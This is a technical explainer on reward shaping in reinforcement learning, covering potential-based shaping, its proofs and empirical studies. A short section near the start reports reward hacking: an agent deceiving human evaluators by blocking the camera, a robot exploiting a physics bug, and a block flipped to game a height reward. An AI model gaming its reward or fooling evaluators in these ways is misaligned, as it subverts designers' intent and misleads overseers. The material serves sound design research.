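Some exploration bonuses never run out. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict can keep earning reward by watching a screen of random images. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent in a simulated maze got stuck watching such a screen. They also describe a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon and found that the game's bushes had the same effect.

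A designer can also help an agent find the goal without changing the reward. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trains a controller to swing up a pole on a moving cart and hold it upright. To get there as fast as possible, the paper recommends a plain cost function with no shaping, because shaping may affect the learned policy in unwanted ways. Without shaping, the search takes a long time, and individual runs first found the target area after about 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes. As an alternative to shaping, the paper adds one successful episode from a known good policy to the initial training data.

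### Shaping as one source of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer intended. A badly designed shaping term is one cause. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, points out that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form may keep filling in fields and never submit the form.

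Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples and describe several causes unrelated to shaping. In one case, the task reward was incomplete. A robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. The cart that drove off the ledge to save energy also had a reward that correctly measured the wrong thing.

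In other cases the error was in the human evaluation or in the simulator, so making the shaping term safe would not have fixed it. An agent whose reward came from human evaluators held its hand between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the physics.

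Krakovna and colleagues also argue that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. This could happen with the cart. When b = 3, a learner that looks only one move ahead always moves right, so it docks. A learner that can plan further learns that turning back at cell 4 earns more reward. A designer who switches to a better algorithm therefore needs to check the bonus again, even if it caused no trouble with the old one.

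## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the optimum alone

A bonus for moving right is safe for the cart only below a threshold, and the threshold depends on the discount factor, the energy cost and the loops in the corridor. Potential-based shaping rewards progress without any such threshold. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Without discounting, a move to a state with a higher potential earns exactly what the move back costs. The name comes from physics, where the work done against gravity in climbing a hill depends on the heights of the start and the finish but not on the path between them. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, develop this analogy formally, with F as the counterpart of a gradient.

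Ng, Harada and Russell published the central theorem in 1999, in the paper that Klassen's slides present. If γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded and equals 0 at every terminal state, then a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. The theorem holds for any task reward and any transition probabilities, so the designer can rely on it without knowing how the environment works. It also holds for a badly chosen potential, which may slow learning but can't change which policies are optimal.

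### The cart with a potential

A natural potential for the cart is minus the distance to the dock. The ledge is five cells from the dock, but it is a terminal state, so its potential is 0.

| Cell | Φ | F for a move right | F for a move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

A cart that starts in cell 2 does no better by driving off the ledge than by docking, despite the reward of 4.0 for going over. It must first move to cell 1 and lose 0.6, so the total return from falling is −0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.0. Docking also returns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.0, as does shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever. With the penalty of 10 for falling, the returns are as follows.

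| Behaviour | Task return | Gain from F | Return under R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | −2.71 | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Shuttling | −10 | 3.0 | −7 |
| Falling | −10.9 | 3.0 | −7.9 |

Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes explain the theorem by saying that it earns none. A trip from cell 3 to cell 4 and back earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. But every policy still collects a total of 2.0 from F starting at cell 3, because the trip delays everything that follows by two moves. The 2.0 still to come is then worth only 0.81 × 2.0 = 1.62, and 0.38 + 1.62 = 2.0.

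### Two proofs

The first proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and loses the same amount on leaving, and likewise for every later state except the last. The last state's term, γ^N Φ(s_N), is 0 if the run ends in a terminal state, where Φ is 0, and shrinks to 0 if the run never ends, because Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is 3.0 for the cart. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank.

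Because this is true of every run, it is also true on average when chance is involved. If the starting state varies, the gain is minus the average potential of the starting states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same expression from a linear program for finding the optimal policy.

The terms cancel only if F uses the same discount factor as the learner. Without it, F becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the kind of improvement reward that ranked the two delivery schedules wrongly.

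The second proof, which Klassen sets out, uses the Bellman equation for the optimal action values Q*:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum, which is allowed because Φ(s′) doesn't depend on a′:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

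Writing Q′ for Q* − Φ turns this into

Q′(s, a) = expected value of [R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q′ = Q* − Φ. Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. In cell 2, for example, the cart's action values are −2.71 for right and −4.10 for left. Shaping changes them to 0.29 and −1.10, which leaves the gap at 1.39.

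The second proof also applies to suboptimal policies, which matters because training seldom reaches the exact optimum. The identity Q′ = Q − Φ holds for the action values of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls exactly 0.1 short under the task reward.

Some algorithms choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the differences between action values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves these policies unchanged too. Doubling the reward does change them, because it doubles the differences and so makes the agent favour the better actions more strongly.

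Without discounting, the theorem needs a further condition. Klassen's version requires every policy to reach an absorbing state eventually with probability 1. The cart doesn't meet this condition because it can wander forever.

### Why other terms can still be safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term may change the optimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", as they write in their abstract. No other form is therefore guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. It does not follow that every useful shaping term must be potential-based, though Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes draw that conclusion.

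A short argument shows where the converse comes from. Suppose that some policies collect more from F than others do. Now imagine a task whose reward is R = −F/2. The agent trains on R + F = F/2, which is exactly −R, so the best policies for the task become the worst and the worst become the best. A term that is safe for every task reward must therefore give all policies the same total from any given state. Call this total −Φ(s). If a move from s leads to s′ with certainty, the total from s is F plus γ times the total from s′:

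−Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), and so F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more, for instance that a robot moves between neighbouring squares of a grid, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that even with this kind of knowledge, potential-based terms are the only ones that are safe for every task reward and every environment that fits what the designer knows. The result holds as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

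The designer therefore has to know something about the task reward, or the exact transition probabilities, to use another kind of term safely. A bonus of 1 for each move right is not potential-based, but it is harmless for the cart because it is below the threshold of 2.41. That threshold is proportional to the energy used per move. If a lighter cart used only 0.4 units per move, the same bonus would make shuttling better than docking, with a return of 1.74 against 1.63. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy however much energy the cart uses.

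Skalse and colleagues classify the reward changes that keep the set of optimal policies the same.

| Change to the reward | Where it is safe |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Every environment |
| Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at terminal states | Every environment |
| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average | Environments with the same transition probabilities |
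| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | The environment in which the designer checked it |

For an example of the third kind, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1 for the second does not change the action's average reward. But if the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the adjustment raises that average by 0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every action, this kind of adjustment can make any policy look optimal. An engineer who adjusts a reward in a simulator and then continues training on the real machine could have this problem.

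For the last kind, they give an exact test. A new reward R′ keeps the optimal policies if there is a function Ψ such that

expected value of [R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under R. The cart with a bonus of 1 passes with Ψ = 0 everywhere. Each move right now has a reward of 0, which gives equality, and each move left has a reward of −1 or −11. In a large problem the test is hard to use, because the designer would have to know the optimal actions already.

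### The potential of a terminal state

The first proof requires Φ(s_N) to be 0 when the run ends. A designer can easily break this condition by setting the potential of every cell to minus its distance to the dock, which gives the ledge a potential of −5 instead of 0.

If the cart isn't charged for falling, the energy cost alone makes the ledge the best destination. Shaping with Φ(ledge) = 0 adds 3.0 to both returns, raising falling from −1.9 to 1.1 and docking from −2.71 to 0.29, so falling is still optimal. With Φ(ledge) = −5, shaping changes the return for falling by 3.0 − 0.81 × 5 = −1.05, to −2.95. Docking still returns 0.29, so it becomes optimal.

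The shaping term has changed the objective, even if the designer likes the result. A potential of −5 on the ledge has the same effect as a penalty of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for falling, and that penalty belongs in J.

In Grześ's example, the same mistake does harm. An agent can choose between two goals, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the designer gives the first goal a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, entering them adds 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the worthless goal at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting Φ to 0 wherever a run ends solves the problem. Setting F to 0 on the last move, as Grześ had earlier suggested, does not, because the states just before the two goals can differ in potential in the same way.

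Without discounting, giving all terminal states the same potential C is enough to keep the optimal policy unchanged. With discounting, this leaves a term γ^N C in the return, where N is the number of steps in the run. A positive C then gives the agent a reason to finish early, and a negative C gives it a reason to delay.

The condition also applies when several agents learn together. When it holds, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game, which are the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Grześ describes a two-step game for two players with three possible outcomes, worth 10, 9 and −10. Giving the worst outcome a large enough potential creates a new equilibrium in which both players aim for that outcome.

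The condition also explains the earlier result about adding a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding k to each step's reward amounts to using a constant potential of k/(γ − 1). For k = 2 and γ = 0.9, this potential is −20. Ordinary moves then earn 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2, but the last move earns 20 because the terminal potential is 0. The extra 18 preserves the original ranking of docking and wandering.

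Time limits need more care. Grześ requires a potential of 0 at any state where a run stops, including one stopped by a time limit. That is right for a learner that treats the cut-off as a true end. A learner that instead adds its estimate of the last state's value, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, should keep the ordinary potential. Its estimate under shaping is V(s′) − Φ(s′), so the two potentials cancel:

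γΦ(s′) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = γV(s′)

In an experiment by Müller and Kudenko, an agent in a grid world lost 1 per step, and the program treated reaching the 250-step limit as entering a terminal state. They lowered the potentials of all non-terminal states by a constant, so the agent received a large positive shaping reward when it ran out of time. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time, and never learned to reach the goal in the training time available.

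### Shaping as a first guess

In 2003, Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping does the same job as a good choice of starting values. The proof concerns Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a table of action values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Imagine two learners. The first trains on R + F, and its table starts at 0. The second trains on R alone, and its table starts at Φ(s) for every action in state s. Suppose that both have the same experiences and that the second learner's values are still exactly Φ higher than the first's. Its correction is then

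r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where Q stands for the first learner's values. The two potentials in this expression make up F, so the first learner makes the same correction, and the difference between the tables remains Φ. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between actions in the same state. Under such a rule the two learners also behave identically.

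For the cart's first move right from cell 2, the shaped learner's bracket is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. The other learner starts with −3 in cell 2 and −2 in cell 3, so its bracket is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 0.2. For a first move left, both get −1.6. After one try in each direction, both learners favour moving right. A learner with neither shaping nor special starting values gets −1 either way and learns nothing about which direction is better.

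Wiewiora concludes that a designer who stores values in a table should initialize it to Φ and leave the reward unchanged. The equivalence between shaping and initialization also helps explain why a poor potential does no permanent harm, since a learner that keeps exploring gradually corrects poor initial values.

But a poor first guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-reaching tasks. If the starting values are too low, the number of steps needed to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and moves are deterministic, the growth is only polynomial. By this reasoning, a potential that underestimates the remaining cost is safer than one that overestimates it.

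Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to arbitrary learning rules, to neural networks or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of their values. A neural network has no table entries to set, and its starting values depend on random weights, so adding F to the reward is often the easier way to supply the guess. Wiewiora left open whether the equivalence holds for continuous states. It also fails if the potential changes during training, although shaping can still leave the optimal policy unchanged.

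Some learners build a model of the environment and solve it again whenever they learn more. Shaping doesn't change the model's solution, so Grześ concludes that the potentials of well-explored states don't affect how such a learner explores. In R-max, one such algorithm, only the potentials of unexplored states matter, because it treats those states as if the run ended there. Grześ proves that R-max keeps its theoretical guarantees if these potentials are not negative.

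### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the expected return of an optimal agent from each state. Under shaping, the optimal values become V* − Φ, so with Φ = V* they are all 0. The best action in each state then has an expected reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative expected reward. The agent no longer has to work out an action's distant consequences, because the next reward already reflects them.

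The cart's optimal values in cells 1 to 4 are −3.439, −2.71, −1.9 and −1. This table compares the full reward R + F under this potential with the full reward when the potential is minus the distance to the dock.

| Cell | Right, Φ = V* | Left, Φ = V* | Right, Φ = −distance | Left, Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −7.56 | 0.3 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.54 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
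| 4 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | −1.8 |

Under either potential, a cart that looks only one move ahead will dock.

Even the ideal potential, Φ = V*, doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the agent's starting action values still matter. When Müller and Kudenko used this potential in a 25 by 25 grid, the agent learned quickly with starting values of 0, but with values of 1 or −1 it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. At 1, untried actions look better than the correct one, so the agent has to try everything, often more than once. At −1, a poor action tried early can look better than the correct one the agent hasn't tried.

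A designer who knew V* would have no need to learn anything. But a designer who started from a cost often has a rough idea of it. When the task reward is −c, V* is minus the lowest expected cost still to come, so the natural potential is

**Φ(s) = −(estimated remaining cost from s)**

The estimate might come from a distance, a simplified model or the average cost of an existing controller. For example, using minus the distance to the dock gives −3 in cell 2, where the true value is −2.71. This estimate is too low because it ignores discounting.

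Klassen describes two estimates from the 1999 experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid at a cost of 1 per step, and each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress, so the potential is minus the distance divided by 0.8. In the second, the agent has to collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, and the agent has already reached n of the five targets, the potential is

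Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The 0.5 allows for the agent being, on average, about halfway to its next target.

The potential should estimate the cost still to come, not the cost already incurred. For example, knowing how much fuel a vehicle has burned doesn't help the agent choose which way to go next.

In some problems the current state has a cost of its own, as the delivery schedule does after each edit. Then Φ = −J, the negative of the current schedule's cost, is an obvious choice. The task reward is minus the final cost, paid after the third edit, and the potential is 0 once the run has ended. In run A, where the cost goes from 10 to 6, 8 and 3, the rewards are

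10 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6, then 6 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.2, then 8 − 3 = 5

Their discounted sum is 7.57. Run B, which goes straight to 3.5 and stays there, gets 7.165. Run A now correctly ranks ahead, whereas plain improvement rewards put run B ahead. The feedback after each edit can still mislead the agent for a while, since the second edit in run A loses 1.2 even though it leads to the better schedule.

Discounting can also make individual shaping rewards misleading. Suppose a robot is 100 metres from its target, with γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance in metres. Standing still earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and moving away by less than about a metre also earns a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives misleading signals for some small changes. With positive potentials, small improvements earn a negative reward. The optimal policy is unaffected, but an inexperienced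 agent may learn the wrong behaviour at first.

### Searching for the source of a smell

*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to a problem in which the agent doesn't know the remaining distance. A model insect has to find the source of an odour on a grid of 81 by 41 points. Turbulence breaks the odour into patches, so the insect detects it only occasionally and can't follow an increasing concentration to the source. Instead it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible position of the source, and updates it after every detection or failure to detect.

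The insect receives a reward of 1 for reaching the source. With discounting, this ranks policies in the same order as a cost of 1 per step. Because the true state is hidden, the potential has to depend on the belief b:

Φ(b) = −(average of g(D) over the belief)

Here D is the number of steps to a possible source position, and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. The researchers tried several choices of g, including 0.1D and 0.001D². Both proofs also hold with beliefs in place of states.

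Heinonen and colleagues also argue that V* would be the best potential and that a designer has to guess something of similar shape. Their guess matches V* only loosely. It rises as the insect gets closer to the source, but 0.1D gives a potential of −5 at a distance of 50 steps, while V* always lies between 0 and 1 when the reward at the source is 1.

They computed policies with Perseus, an algorithm that repeatedly improves its value estimates for a large sample of beliefs. With a good potential, it needed far fewer rounds, and the unshaped version never performed as well, however many rounds it ran. In one test with a medium-strength source, the shaped policy averaged 39.1 more steps than a direct route to the source, compared with 43.8 more for the best of the simpler search rules. But on small grids of around a hundred points, shaping was unnecessary and even harmful.

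Heinonen and colleagues warn against rewarding the insect for detecting the odour, even though detections carry information about the source. Their reason is that the reward would not be potential-based, and the best policy would no longer be the one that reaches the source soonest.

Shaping sometimes made the policy's performance fluctuate from one round to the next, especially with large potentials and high discount factors (γ). The best potential also depended heavily on γ. The potential 0.1D worked very well at γ = 0.98 but poorly at every other value tested, so the researchers advise choosing γ first.

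## Whether shaping speeds up learning, and how its terms can be withdrawn

The theorem on potential-based shaping holds for any potential, useful or not, so it does not show whether shaping speeds up learning. That depends on the potential, the learner's initial values and how the algorithm computes its targets. Some terms that speed up learning also change the best policy, so a designer who uses them has to withdraw or correct them during training.

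### How far ahead the agent must look

In cell 2, the cart has to look four moves ahead to see that right is better than left. Under the task reward, every move earns −1 unless the cart falls. Over one, two or three moves, the best plan that starts left earns as much as the best plan that starts right. On the fourth move, a cart that went right has already docked and earns 0, while one that went left still earns −1. Looking four moves ahead can mean comparing up to 2⁴ = 16 sequences. With minus the distance to the dock as the potential, the cart needs to compare only two single moves, because moving right earns 0.2 and moving left earns −1.6.

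Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number of moves the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the optimal policy visits, an agent that optimizes over only the next H steps finds the right first action, apart from a small permitted chance of error. The returns must also not be too noisy compared with the gap between the best plan and the alternatives. Shaping cuts the cart's reward horizon from 4 to 1.

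Laud and DeJong built a learning algorithm around this idea and derived a bound on the number of episodes it needs. The bound grows exponentially with H and depends on the number of states that matter for near-optimal behaviour, not on the total number of states. The proof assumes that episodes have a maximum length and begin in one state or a fixed set of states, and the algorithm needs H as an input. Learning takes longer if one of the important states is hard to reach.

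They also tested ordinary Q-learning, which does not explicitly use the horizon, on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They gave the same shaping reward at different intervals, each time as an average over the interval, and ran each version ten times.

| Shaping reward arrives | Episodes until the average walk reached 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
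| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Laud and DeJong chose this shaping function because it had worked best in their earlier work. The experiment therefore measures how much learning suffers when good advice is delayed, and a designer's first shaping function may be much worse.

### Ruling out parts of the search

Shaping can also save an agent from searching places that don't matter. If it starts in the middle of a maze, a rough idea of where the goal lies may be enough to rule out half of the maze. Gupta and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. Their algorithm builds a model of the environment from experience and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value, which may be too low by at most a factor β:

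V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm makes its exploration bonuses roughly proportional to Ṽ, so it explores unpromising states less. It also caps its own value estimates at βṼ. Suppose the best return from the current state is 1, and one action earns nothing immediately and leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.4. With β = 1.5, the cap on that state is 0.6, so the agent gives up the action after a limited number of tries. It also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions. With β = 3, the cap is 1.2, which is too high to rule out the action.

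The theorem bounds how much less total reward the agent earns while learning than an optimal agent would. The main part of the bound depends on the number of states the estimate fails to rule out, not on the total number. Gupta and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and rewards between 0 and 1 that the algorithm knows in advance. They count the same situation at two different times as two states. Their algorithm never adds F to the reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an ordinary learner trained on R + F.

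In simulated mazes, the method helped most when the agent could rule out a whole corridor on the wrong side of the start. It helped less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The researchers made Ṽ by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. A designer does not have those values to start from, and very loose estimates slowed learning.

### Good, bad and learned potentials

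A good potential was easy to write down in the 1999 grid world with four flags. Forbes and colleagues report that a potential based on V* helped the agent learn more quickly to visit its series of goals.

Distance on a grid is of little use for a robot arm that has to open a microwave. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned the potential from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text together. From each pair of camera images, the model picked the one closer to a goal described in words. A second network learned a score from these comparisons. The score was squeezed to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 0.9 to give the potential, which kept it below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

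They tried the method on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In five of the tasks, the program was right about 55% to 75% of the pairs, and shaped agents learned faster than agents rewarded only for success, many of which never found the goal. In the other two tasks, the program was no more accurate than always choosing the same side, and shaping helped only slightly. When the researchers added a score learned in a similar way directly to the reward, it interfered with learning in three of the first five tasks.

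In another test, on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the program with one that knew the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Learning improved once at least 60% of the answers were right. With mostly wrong answers, agents started more slowly than unshaped ones but later overtook them, even when every answer was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping made the agents explore more efficiently, even in the wrong direction. If so, a comparison with an unshaped agent can overstate how much the advice itself helped, and it would be useful to compare with an agent given a deliberately wrong potential too.

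A poor potential can also leave an agent with lower returns at the end of a limited training budget. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, learned potentials from recordings of agents that had sensors the new agent lacked. They tested 18 combinations of simulated task and missing sensor. Their own potential, an approximate upper bound on the optimal value, raised the best return to an average of 1.29 times the unshaped agent's, with a median of 1.09. For two potentials learned by standard methods, the average ratios were 0.85 and 0.96. Their potential raised the return of a one-legged robot without its thigh sensor from 1,450 to 2,762, but lowered that of a four-legged robot without one of its rotation sensors from 3,750 to 2,963. Results varied widely between runs in both cases.

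### Aerofoils and a running humanoid

Some changes to a reward speed up learning without using a potential function. In *Direct Shape Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to design shapes with a high ratio of lift to drag. The agent placed four points and set the curvature at each, a program joined them into a closed shape, and a fluid simulation calculated the reward. Each episode was one design. With the plain reward, performance levelled off after about 3,000 shapes. When the researchers doubled positive rewards and left negative ones unchanged, performance levelled off after about 1,500 shapes and was slightly better.

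Potential-based shaping could not have helped here, because every episode starts from the same state and ends after one action, so F is always −Φ(s₀), the same constant for every shape. Doubling positive rewards, by contrast, makes good designs count for more in each update. It leaves the best single shape unchanged if the simulation always gives a shape the same score. If scores vary, it can make the agent favour risk, as other curved functions of the cost can. For example, an even chance of 4 or −4 averages 2 after the doubling instead of 0. The evidence comes from a single design problem.

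For a running robot, potential-based shaping improved consistency more than learning speed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid with three extra terms, for upright posture, body height and leg alignment. They compared the direct form, which adds Φ to the reward at every step, with the potential-based form and with no extra terms. They trained each version ten times. All three reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but its final results had about half the variance of the other two.

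The potential-based and direct forms differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied each term's weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based terms worked about as well at most weights in this range. With large weights in the direct form, the robot satisfied the extra terms at the expense of running. Even at the tuned weights, a direct reward for a height of 0.60 metres held the body at 0.596 metres, while the potential-based form let it run at 0.639 metres.

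Their potential-based terms were not exactly of the safe form. They used F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without a discount factor, because training was faster and more stable that way, while the learner itself discounted by 0.99. In a run that never ends, the discounted sum of these terms is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The term in square brackets is the bonus the agent would receive under the direct form. So at γ = 0.99, the agent receives 1% of that bonus, or 10% of the original bonus if the designer multiplies the weight by ten. This remainder can change the best policy, but it is small enough to explain why rescaling did so little harm.

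### Longer targets can cancel shaping

The algorithm may be another reason for the small gain in speed. Jeon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually judges an action by the rewards over many following steps. A target that covers n steps has the form

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_{n−1} + γⁿV(s_n)

Shaping changes the n-step target by only γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. If the episode ends within the n steps, the change is just −Φ(s₀). For a cart that starts in cell 2, this adds 3.0 to the return whichever way the cart goes, so a learner that judges actions by complete runs learns nothing from the shaping.

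Juliani and colleagues say they avoided PPO because of this cancelling. They chose soft actor-critic, which learns from one-step targets, so each target directly includes the change in potential after an action. In practice, the cancelling is often incomplete, because PPO usually mixes targets of several lengths, and Φ(s_n) still gives the learner information when a target stops before the end of the episode. That information fades as the value estimates improve, because an accurate estimate under shaping is V − Φ, and its −Φ(s_n) cancels the Φ(s_n) from the shaping terms. This agrees with Wiewiora's proof that shaping acts like an initial guess at the values.

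### Matching the potential to the starting values

The experiment in the 25 by 25 grid showed that even an ideal potential can fail to guide the agent if the starting values are badly matched to it. Suppose all the cart's action values start at 5. The first time it tries the correct move, right, in cell 2, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. This is below 5, so the untried left move now looks better. In general, a first try raises an action's value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value, which is 0.5 here.

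The 2025 paper by Müller and Kudenko proposes a simple fix. It shifts the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every move between such states. The recommended value is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the starting value and r is the usual task reward per step. For the cart, b = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the potential of every non-terminal cell drops by 15. The first targets in cell 2 become 6.2 for right and 4.4 for left, and the cart repeats the correct move.

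The shift has a drawback at the ends of the corridor. Terminal states must keep a potential of 0, so a move into one gains 15 instead of 1.5. Falling off the ledge from cell 1 now earns 8 immediately, while the first target for moving right is 6.3. Docking is still the best policy, but a cart that enters cell 1 early in training will at first tend to go off the ledge.

In Müller and Kudenko's grid world, only agents with the recommended shift learned the task within 250,000 steps, and some of those got stuck when the reward was −1 per step. They also tested neural networks, whose starting values they could not set exactly, and trained ten times with each setting. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step. With speed as the potential, only shifts of b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best, as the formula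 predicts for starting values near 0. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, every shift of 0 or less sped up learning, and every positive shift ruined it.

### Fading a term to zero

A bonus that changes the best policy can still be useful if the designer removes it in time. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), from *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), does this on a fixed schedule. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent multiplies the expected return from shaping by a weight that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The designer chooses C, the number of episodes this takes.

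In the cart example, a bonus of 3 for each move right makes shuttling the best policy. Docking becomes best again once the effective bonus falls below 2.41, which happens at a weight of about 0.8, a fifth of the way through the schedule. In a real task the designer doesn't know this point, so they have to fade the bonus completely. The agent can still find the optimal policy if enough training time remains and it has not stopped exploring. If the bonus fades too soon, the agent may never find the reward that the bonus was meant to lead it to.

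Gradually raising a cost is equivalent to gradually withdrawing an auxiliary term. If the designer first charges only a fraction k of each step's cost c, the training reward is −kc, which equals −c plus an auxiliary term of (1 − k)c. As k rises to 1, this term shrinks to zero. This can help an untrained walking robot, which might otherwise learn to fall quickly to escape its penalties.

The fraction should not start at 0 if the cost is the agent's only reason to finish, as it is for the cart. With k = 0.1, docking returns −0.27, wandering −1 and falling −9.19, so the cart already has a reason to dock and a much stronger reason to stay off the ledge.

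### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve a potential instead of removing it. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if the potential carries a time index:

F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

The potential added when the agent arrives in a state, before discounting, must equal the potential subtracted when it leaves. The sum then telescopes as before, under the usual conditions. If the designer revises the potential in between, the subtraction must still use the old value.

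This pairing rule also shows how to fade a potential. With a weight w that changes at every step, the safe term is γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s). Multiplying F by w_t instead leaves an unpaired γ(w_t − w_{t+1})Φ(s′) at each step. Changing the weight only between episodes is an easy way to avoid this.

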